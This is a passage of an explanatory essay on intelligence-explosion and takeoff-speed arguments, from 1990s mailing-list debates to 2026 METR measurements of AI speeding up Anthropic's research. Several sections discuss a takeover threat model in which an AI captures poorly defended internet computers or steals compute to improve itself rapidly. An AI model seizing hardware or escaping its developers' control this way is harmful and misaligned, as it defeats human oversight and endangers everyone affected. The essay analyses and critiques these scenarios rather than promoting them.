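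Extra effort may also produce less progress than the ratio suggests. The guide's one test case was renewable energy, where government funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980. Measures of technical progress showed surprisingly little response, and some of the curves were "shockingly straight". One example can't establish a rule, but Bostrom's argument depends on a large rise in optimization power having a large effect.

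### The speed explosion

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an argument in 1985 that makes p equal to 2, and Yudkowsky condensed it into a few lines in 1996. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates it under the name "speed explosion". Suppose computers double in speed every two years while people design them. Then AIs of human ability, running on the computers they design, take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of thinking takes one calendar year, the one after that takes six months, and the one after that three. The total is

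2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Nearly all of them come at the very end. After ten doublings the designers are running 1,024 times as fast as when they started, and about a day and a half of the four years is left.

The exponent is 2 because a faster computer gains more speed from each doubling and its designers also reach the next doubling sooner. If the designers could use each gain as soon as they made it, instead of waiting for the next generation of chips, c would be about 0.35 per year and speed would become infinite after 2.9 years.

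Chalmers separates this from the intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs one that is more intelligent and not just faster. Either could happen without the other. If each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years. He says physics rules out the infinite version, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, so the process could still go a long way. He assumed only that the step from an AI that surpasses the cleverest person to one far beyond that would happen "within decades", although he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable.

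The four-year sum leaves out the time it takes to manufacture chips. If making each new generation took three months however fast the designers worked, there could be at most four doublings a year, or a 16-fold increase. That is very fast, but the growth would be exponential and would not become infinite in a finite time. By September 1998, Yudkowsky had said that he meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible scenario, because nothing guarantees that the doublings continue. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

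Software doesn't need a factory, and Billy Brown, another member of the Extropians list, built his version on that in January 1999. He was answering objections from Sandberg, and he began by saying that a super-AI was neither inevitable nor even the most likely outcome. It became a serious possibility only under six conditions:

1. People can build an AI that writes software as well as a competent human.
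2. They don't manage it until computers are much faster than the human mind, which he guessed would be between 2010 and 2020.
3. They manage it before they have made much progress in enhancing human intelligence.
4. Beings far more intelligent than humans are possible.
5. Greater intelligence doesn't need an extraordinary explosion of computing power. Doubling it might take a hundred times the speed, but not vastly more than that.
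6. A big enough lead in intelligence and speed beats any realistic advantage in resources.

Brown wrote, "Discard any one of these, and you no longer have a problem." If they all hold, the first coding AI is no cleverer than a human programmer, but it works far faster and makes no typing errors. Brown called the result a "discontinuity in innovation speed". He wrote that if people write code at speed X, the AI writes it at X⁶, or perhaps X³ or X¹⁰, depending on the hardware. The value of such an expression depends on the units of X, so he probably meant a speed-up of several orders of magnitude, which would cut years of programming to days, hours or minutes. The researchers could still safely switch the AI off at that point, but Brown didn't expect them to. The AI would then learn to use the same hardware to think better, not just faster.

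This argument depends mostly on Brown's second condition. The jump happens because the hardware already exists when the program is written. If the first AI able to code like a person needs a roomful of expensive machines and runs at about human speed, it adds the equivalent of one programmer. Even a very fast AI coder speeds up only the part of research that is coding. If coding is 80% of the work and the AI cuts the time it takes to zero, the remaining 20% still takes as long as before, so the whole project goes five times as fast.

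### Do the easy gains run out?

Hanson's challenge to Yudkowsky in 1998 included three lessons from past growth in human ability. A more intelligent creature is better at making any given improvement, but it has already made the easy ones. Growth is also social, because a whole economy improves together, rather than one creature improving itself. And since big, easy gains are rare, most progress comes from many small ones. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of big gains when nothing else had.

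Hanson pursued the same question on a larger scale. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that discussions of the Singularity tended to wander, so he organized one that he hoped would stay focused. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, including Good, Drexler, Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen commented, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could then join the discussion on the Extropians list for two weeks in September 1998.

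In his own comment, Hanson wrote that people imagine an engineer who redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, and assume that the next 1% will be just as hard as the last. Under that assumption, a smarter engineer finishes each step sooner, and the steps shorten until intelligence becomes infinite, which is p = 2 in the growth formula. But if the work needed for another 1% rises in proportion to the engineer's intelligence, p falls to 1, and if it rises faster, p drops below 1. Hanson thought experience pointed to rising difficulty. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and later years add less. Computers had made chip designers far more capable for decades, yet chips had kept improving at the same steady rate because the designs had become harder.

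Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's account of human genetic evolution, but only for the past 50,000 years. Over longer periods, he argued, evolution is mostly stable, with occasional leaps such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. He saw the history of AI similarly, as a few big wins, including neural networks and Eurisko, in "a vast wasteland of useless failures". He also thought human history was the wrong comparison, because evolution is a separate process that improved people, whereas a seed AI would improve itself.

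The leaps are weak support for a runaway. They show that sudden gains happen, but each came long after the one before, and a runaway needs each gain to bring on the next one faster. The point about structure is better, because people have never been able to redesign their own brains, so we can't tell from their history what would happen if they could. This argument removes Hanson's evidence for a low p, but it isn't evidence for a high p.

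Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, disagreed with Vinge only about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become unimaginable to us in a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge's reason seemed to be that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. Hanson objected that progress, if measured by economic growth, had not followed processor speed. Growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and vastly faster computers had little effect on growth in the twentieth century.

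Hal Finney suggested that computers might still have contributed too little of the world's total thinking power to matter. This is a reasonable answer to the second problem, but not to the first. It also means that a long period without visible acceleration is poor evidence against acceleration later.

Vinge's own defence was an analogy. Natural selection tests designs in the real world, humans test ideas in their heads many times faster, and machines would run such simulations faster again. Vinge said he expected the transition to be "superfast" but hoped for a slow one, which would be "ever so much safer". He denied that anything would become infinite. Hanson eventually gave up pressing him for details, complaining that Vinge wouldn't elaborate on or defend his dramatic opinions about speed.

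Vinge gave a good account of how he might be wrong. He imagined analysts in 2050 using a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" to explain why no Singularity had happened. The rule is that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Under this rule, a program whose hardware went from a million units to a billion would become only 50% more effective, since the logarithm goes from 6 to 9. Vinge didn't claim the rule was true, but suggested watching how people build very large systems. If they kept engineering them step by step, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, the Singularity was probably on its way. The later shift to neural networks, which developers train instead of writing line by line, is evidence for Vinge's view by his own test, but it doesn't show whether the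 transition would take days or decades.

Max More, a co-founder of the Extropy Institute, accepted that human-level AI would come but questioned whether runaway self-improvement would follow. He pointed out that the world already contained plenty of human-level intelligence, and human cognitive scientists had not yet built anything smarter. He expected a "Surge, not a Singularity". An AI has an advantage over cognitive scientists because it can read and edit its own program, but More was right that human-level intelligence doesn't guarantee knowing how to make something smarter.

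### A reactor and three futures

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the quarrel into a research problem. He called its central quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking ability an AI gains by using what it has to improve itself. To explain why this quantity matters so much, he described the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. He added that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

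Each neutron in Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite could split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi brought k to 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled about every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction could not have sustained itself. If k had been 1.0006 from the prompt neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. In Yudkowsky's analogy, the late neutrons correspond to improvements that have to wait for something slow, such as a new chip factory. An AI becomes "prompt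 critical", in his terms, if it can improve itself quickly without such waits, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on existing machines.

He then described three possible futures:

- **k below 1, the "intelligence fizzle".** Each step up in performance takes many times more computing than the last, so an AI that invests an amount of work w gets back only log(w). With w = 1,000 and logarithms to base 10, the first return is 3. Reinvesting it raises the return to 3.0013, and after that almost nothing changes.
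- **k slightly above 1, the "intelligence combustion".** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, although it is full of intelligent agents reinvesting their discoveries. AIs join in and growth gradually speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a small part of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
- **k well above 1 without the slow steps, the "intelligence explosion".** The first AI to get sustained returns from improving itself leaves everyone behind.

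Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence for the explosion. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in thinking ability evidently didn't require exponentially growing effort. People have also never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves bigger or faster brains, as an AI could. He conceded in a footnote that this was "incredibly oversimplified". It is still a reasonable argument against the fizzle, at least up to human level. It is weaker against combustion, because the effort it took to evolve a brain may bear little relation to the effort an engineer needs, and because further improvement may get harder near the human level.

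The paper left the question open. Yudkowsky asked for explicit return curves that could be tested against history. He hoped to learn whether an AI could go critical, but did not expect to calculate when. Chalmers had framed the same uncertainty as a "proportionality thesis", which Yudkowsky quotes. It holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The thesis alone is not enough for an explosion. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last but takes just as long to design, growth is exponential and p is 1. For p to exceed 1, each generation must also take less time to design than the last, or the percentage gains must grow.

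### Could one project pull away from the world?

The network scenario requires one AI to become more capable than the others, as well as fast progress. If thousands of companies and their AIs all improved together, an AI trying to seize the internet would meet defenders about as capable as itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

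Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks a venture capitalist for money. It has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep its improvements secret and repeat the process until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance, and why anyone who would turn UberTool down should believe the same story about a small team of AIs.

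Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team correctly foresaw what such tools would look like, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

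Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He focused on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round, and how much earlier wins help with later ones. He thought these explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. A better mouse saves an engineer time but doesn't improve the engineer's brain. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs should have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

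Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what would make one competitor's lead larger or smaller. Hanson listed factors such as how easily information leaks to rivals, and whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones. He thought the winners in farming and industry had gained less of a lead than those in earlier transitions, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. Yudkowsky added that rivals can share a good design unless patents stop them, whereas an AI that takes over the internet's poorly defended computers can then defend them against other AIs. This kind of theft would give the leader an advantage that nobody could copy, but it doesn't explain how the AI got ahead to begin with.

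Hanson later restated his side in *Foom Debate, Again*. He understood Yudkowsky to claim that an unnoticed "small project machine in a basement" could grow powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. Hanson argued that this would be a sudden and lasting jump in the world's overall growth rate, and he counted only three such jumps in the past few million years: the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone in that time. He granted that an AI's power to redesign its own mind would be new, but thought one more factor was unlikely to cause a fourth jump without some special reason to expect it.

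Yudkowsky called this style of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with the comparison that suits it. Hanson said he was claiming only a "useful if weak" starting point. Three cases are very few, but they are enough that Yudkowsky has to explain what is special about self-redesign. His explanation was the feedback argument again, in which p is still unknown.

### Would a mediocre version come first?

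A jump also requires that people cannot first build an AI that is slightly worse at improving itself. If they can, they probably will, and the world will have some experience of it before the better one arrives. Sandberg made a version of this objection to Leitl in May 2001, when he pointed out that Leitl's account of wasted hardware assumed a sudden leap in software.

Sandberg agreed that software lagged behind hardware but thought the lag would correct itself. Buying a faster computer was then cheaper than improving a slow program, but if chips stopped getting faster for a while, companies would have a strong reason to use the ones they had more efficiently. Leitl doubted that anyone would invest much in a method that might take decades to pay off. Sandberg thought programmers knew about the waste and were wary of remedies only because so many had failed. They followed fashion so quickly,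 he added, that they were unlikely to ignore a method that produced a measurable improvement. The industry's rush into neural networks in the 2010s, after they began winning image recognition contests, looks much more like Sandberg's prediction than Leitl's.

Sandberg also criticized the feedback loop. Leitl wanted to breed programs by artificial evolution and to let the mutation function, the rule that produces new variants, evolve as well. He expected that with enough computing power devoted to evolving it, the rule would "suddenly start becoming much better". Sandberg had tried evolving mutation functions and found it "a very hard problem". A rule that works well for one kind of task fails on another, and he thought no good rule existed for complex, badly defined tasks. Evolution was good at producing small specialized parts but poor at joining them together.

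Leitl replied that nobody had tried evolution properly. Researchers used tiny populations, ran them for a few generations with a fixed mutation rule, and complained that the method didn't scale. Living things, he argued, have evolved a genetic code in which a mutation can move a limb elsewhere on the body without turning it into a random mass of tissue. "To use evolution to produce solutions, we must first learn to evolve," he wrote, and he expected several sudden transitions on the way. This explains the disappointing early results well, but in making the argument Leitl concedes that the loop had not started. If people must work on the process for decades to get it going, they have a long time to see it coming.

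In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) generalized the objection. He argued that it's usually easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something, so somebody will have a slightly worse version of a transformative AI first. That AI would already change the world a great deal, so he expects a takeoff that is slow by his own measure, which is how fast world output doubles.

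*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes a debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano from late 2021. Christiano answered the feedback argument by saying that people will have an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before they have one that is brilliant at it. Yudkowsky replied that a chain reaction fizzles at k = 0.999 and runs away at k = 1.001, so a tiny improvement in the AI could start a runaway. He also asked how much time would separate the mediocre AI from the brilliant one. Humans went from mediocre to much better in 10,000 years, which is very fast by the standards of evolution, and the equivalent for AI might be a month or an hour.

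Crossing the threshold of k = 1 produces a sudden change only if the cycles are very short or if k rises well above 1 immediately afterwards. After a thousand generations, a reaction with k = 0.999 has fallen to 37% of its starting level, and one with k = 1.001 has grown 2.7-fold. A thousand generations take only a moment in a reactor, where each lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but they would take 250 years if each generation of AI took three months.

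Yudkowsky's other main example was the evolution of chimpanzees and humans. By his account, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't selected for the ability to produce technology. Chimpanzees may have been a few simple changes away from being much better at it, with no selection pressure for those changes. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so he argued that they would find such changes early and one at a time. Yudkowsky accepted part of this but didn't think it made smooth progress the most likely outcome. Christiano's argument seems stronger, though it assumes that companies can tell which abilities their systems lack.

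The essay mostly sides with Christiano, arguing that AI can help with research before it can do everything a researcher does. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work, although some problems need a brilliant professor. Likewise, AI can do a growing share of the research while people do the rest, so the feedback loop speeds up gradually. This makes a jump without warning less likely, but the later stages could still be fast. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

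Smooth progress can also feel like a jump to the people living through it. The essay's example is an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces only a paper in a minor journal, but at the same growth rate, the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

The two men struggled to find predictions on which they differed, because both expected steady growth in the near future and Yudkowsky expected it to continue until a sudden takeoff. Steady growth so far is therefore weak evidence for either view. A better test would be to measure how much AI already contributes to AI research, and whether that contribution is shortening the time to the next improvement.

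## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI was probably the main reason. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear right answer or score.

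### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to study its AI development (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

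The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings roughly as much progress as two years did earlier. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR settled on "around twice" and wrote that it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

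METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without it Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR thought other causes had probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

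Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the material "could accelerate other AI developers". METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the redactions to mean that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he suggested that Congress ask to see the full version.

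### How much faster are the researchers?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the researchers' output. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. Training compute was not growing any faster, so all the extra progress had to come from better methods. If methods used to supply half of the progress, doubling the total would require them to supply one and a half times the old total, which is three times their earlier contribution. Cotra estimated that their contribution would have to be two to three times as large.

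Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, progress on methods rises with the square root of the work. Doubling the progress therefore takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra also allowed for the easy ideas running out and estimated a speed-up of about tenfold, which she called very uncertain. She noted that Anthropic staff informally reported about twelvefold.

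The match is less reassuring than it looks. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean eight times as much research. But Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that a line of code was as good and as compact as before. Others at METR disagreed with him. The assumption is a weak point, because an AI that writes three lines where a person would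 write one increases the amount of code without getting more done.

If Cotra is roughly right, a tenfold gain in research labour has only doubled the pace of progress. That is a large effect for a company, but much of the gain in labour does not translate into faster AI development.

### A late start on reasoning models?

The blogger nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic may simply have caught up with OpenAI, in a comment posted after METR published on the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are trained by reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for getting a problem right. Anthropic's models showed a similar speed-up only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up, since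 the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, and nostalgebraist asked why the second should have a different cause.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in April 2026 that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and it attributed this to reasoning models. The gains were mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's figure for Anthropic also fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

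The difference matters for takeoff because a new training method can raise the pace once and leave it there, whereas AI that speeds up research should raise the pace again as it improves. Nostalgebraist's explanation fits METR's view that other factors helped at the start, but conflicts with its view of what was keeping the pace high a year later. METR's reasons for that second view are redacted. Its access gives its judgment weight, but the published scores can't rule out Nostalgebraist's simpler explanation.

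### Longer tasks

METR also tracks what models can do, whatever the cause of the improvement. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and has AI models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

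In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. Growing from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought the figure to about 47 hours. This is a rough check because METR changed the tasks in between, and the gap between 3.6 and 4.2 months is not evidence that the doublings are getting closer together.

The models did much worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because nobody can quickly check whether, say, a new research direction was a good choice. An AI that can do a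 day's programming but can't choose what to program will greatly speed up a research team without replacing it.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic's threshold

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

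By the end of November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, a looser process than the one discussed on the mailing lists. His remark and October's figures can both be right, since AI may do a large share of the work while overall progress stays on its old trend, for instance if it is making up for ideas getting harder to find. The figures deserve more weight until DeepMind publishes new ones, because they are measurements and his remark is an executive's opinion.

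Anthropic's safety policy includes a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to that progress, and AI automating research is a plausible cause.

In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup of just under twofold. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of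 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR had reported five days before the amended filing that the pace had already roughly doubled. Because Anthropic's announcement is partly a forecast, it adds less to METR's measurement than it might seem to.

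### How this differs from a seed AI

Claude writes code, runs experiments and looks for bugs, and Anthropic's staff use the results to train another model. Claude doesn't rewrite its own program, unlike the seed AI that Yudkowsky described in 2001. The new model can help develop the next one only after a long training run in a data center. In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, these training runs are the delayed neutrons, which slow the reaction down.

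Each cycle of the loop therefore takes months. It also depends on chips, electricity, money and people who decide what to try. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". Yudkowsky's August 2001 definition of a hard takeoff requires that the AI need no significant further human input, so by that definition one had not begun.

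Clemmensen's partnership of people and computer is closer in one respect, though he thought it would need only a few hours. Anthropic also somewhat resembles UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company that uses its own tools to improve them. Hanson doubted that an investor would believe such a plan, but by November 2026 a company preparing to sell shares could report a much milder version in its filing.

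None of this requires an AI to leave its developer's computers, so faster AI-assisted development at Anthropic is evidence only for the first claim of the network scenario, that each improvement in AI helps produce the next.

### Will the pace keep rising?

If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old one, each year will bring as much progress as two years did before. That isn't a runaway, which would require the pace to keep increasing.

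Cotra warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made as much progress as would have taken two years at the old pace. If the pace doubled again each time Anthropic made that much progress, the next equal amount would take six months, the one after that three months, and the whole endless series would fit into twelve months. Like Solomonoff's speed explosion, this calculation assumes that the doublings continue, which nothing guarantees. Cotra pointed out that as easy ideas run out, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace.

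Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies intelligence explosions, split the loop into stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better AI adds research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He thought METR's findings made the first stage look much stronger than he had believed. They also counted against the view of some economists that a shortage of computing power will cancel out almost any gain in labour, since the pace of progress had doubled without faster growth in compute. But the shortage could still take hold later, which Davidson had always found more plausible. He concluded that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought, but that whether progress would then keep accelerating "could go either way". In the growth formula, one observed rise in pace fits a p above or below 1.

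*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic again redacted the details. Informed people had also underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that this feedback loop will soon stall, though it doesn't make a takeoff within days any more likely while each new model takes months to train.

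If Davidson's shortage arrives, it will also weaken Yudkowsky's 2001 assumption that software was the main constraint, which led him to give captured computers a small role. An AI with plenty of ideas but too few machines to test them on would gain much more from other people's hardware, provided its experiments could run there.

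## Would captured computers make an AI more intelligent?

Leitl's version of the network scenario depends on the unused capacity argument, in which a much better program becomes far more capable by using the hardware that ordinary programs waste. In the May 2001 post setting out the argument, Leitl called the future network "A brain the size of a planet, potentially". This would require the spare capacity to exist and millions of separate machines to be able to work as one.

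### Wasted hardware

In 1998, Leitl complained about the way engineers built computers. An ordinary computer keeps its data in a separate memory and fetches it a little at a time, so the processor spends much of its time waiting, a problem called the von Neumann bottleneck. Leitl hoped that artificial evolution, working on chips whose circuits software can rearrange, would remove the bottleneck and use nearly every transistor. By April 2001, he also thought that programming languages were "broken" and that bad hardware and bad software were holding each other back.

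Leitl expected the waste to persist even after better chips arrived. Engineers could easily adapt their existing compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, to the new hardware. He argued that many programs would then run orders of magnitude faster on the same number of transistors, so nobody would have a reason to remove the remaining waste. Removing it would also require programmers to give up nearly all their tools and learn to divide a job among many small processors, which few of them understood. His evidence was that even primitive evolutionary methods had produced extremely compact circuits on rearrangeable chips. But these circuits were small, and he admitted that people could neither analyse them nor improve them by hand.

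Rogers, the critic who knew distributed computing, asked for one example of something evolved hardware could do that software couldn't. Leitl answered that it could be fast, which mattered because nobody would recognize an AI that took a million years to say "Hello, world!" Rogers asked what it would be fast at. He thought the number and quality of the transistors set the limit, not their arrangement, and that rearrangeable chips had few advantages outside niche markets.

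Rogers was right about those chips, which never replaced ordinary processors. But arrangement has mattered a great deal for AI. Every leading AI product now runs on processors specialized for doing huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The industry adopted them without help from an evolved program, so the companies that build AI already have much of the gain that Leitl expected a runaway AI to collect.

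Those companies also run the chips fairly efficiently. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running one large model could in theory produce about 640,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Benchmark runs suggested about 400,000 in practice. A program that removed every inefficiency in that setup would raise output by about 60%, far less than a thousandfold. But the comparison only covers how well engineers run an existing model. A better-designed model might get much more out of the same arithmetic, and nobody knows how much.

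In December 1999 another list member, Ken Clements, suggested that a mind might form in the internet's routers, with each router acting like a small cluster of neurons. Leitl thought the network itself would get simpler and that the power would be in the computers connected to it. He thought the network would become dangerous once every game console was roughly as powerful as Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM had just announced with a target of a quadrillion operations a second. A PlayStation 5, released in 2020, can do about a hundredth of that.

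### Is intelligence a matter of computing power?

Sandberg raised a more basic objection on 2 May 2001. He wrote that taking over the network would help an AI only if intelligence depended mostly on resources, whereas the evidence so far pointed to algorithms. He granted that more computing power sped up research, but he had seen nothing, even in the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Robot*, to suggest that it alone would produce smarter behaviour.

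Leitl conceded much of the point in his reply and apologized if he had come across as a brute-force megalomaniac. He wrote that someone could go on "cooking random bitsoup" forever in computers the size of a solar system and get nothing if the starting set-up was wrong. He still held that more computing power helps people find new algorithms faster, so the search needs both a good starting point and enough power. On this view, any number of captured computers would be worthless to a program that didn't already have the right method.

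Since 2001, evidence has emerged of the kind Sandberg said he had not seen. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* attributes the great recent improvement in language models largely to computing power. The amount used to train the leading AI models grew four- to fivefold every year from 2010 to 2024, a total increase of roughly 270 million to 6 billion times. Still, researchers first needed a kind of program that keeps getting better as it grows, which they found in large neural networks. Leitl had conceded something close to this.

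Sandberg returned to the question nine years later, with Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) argued that the amount of spare hardware depends on what has been holding AI back. If it was a lack of hardware, the first human-level AI will need about the biggest machine its builders can afford, leaving little for extra copies, and the AI can't grow much faster than the supply of chips. If it was a lack of ideas, hardware will have gone on improving for years past the necessary level, so the finished program can run in many copies, or very fast, from the first day.

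Sandberg called this second situation a "hardware overhang". AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term similarly, as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software is developed. This is Leitl's argument without the evolved circuits, and it oddly implies that people who think AI is a long way off should expect a more sudden takeoff than people who think it is near. In 2010 Sandberg leaned toward the view that AI was held back by a lack of ideas. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. He thought many of the necessary discoveries had to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for a year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten.

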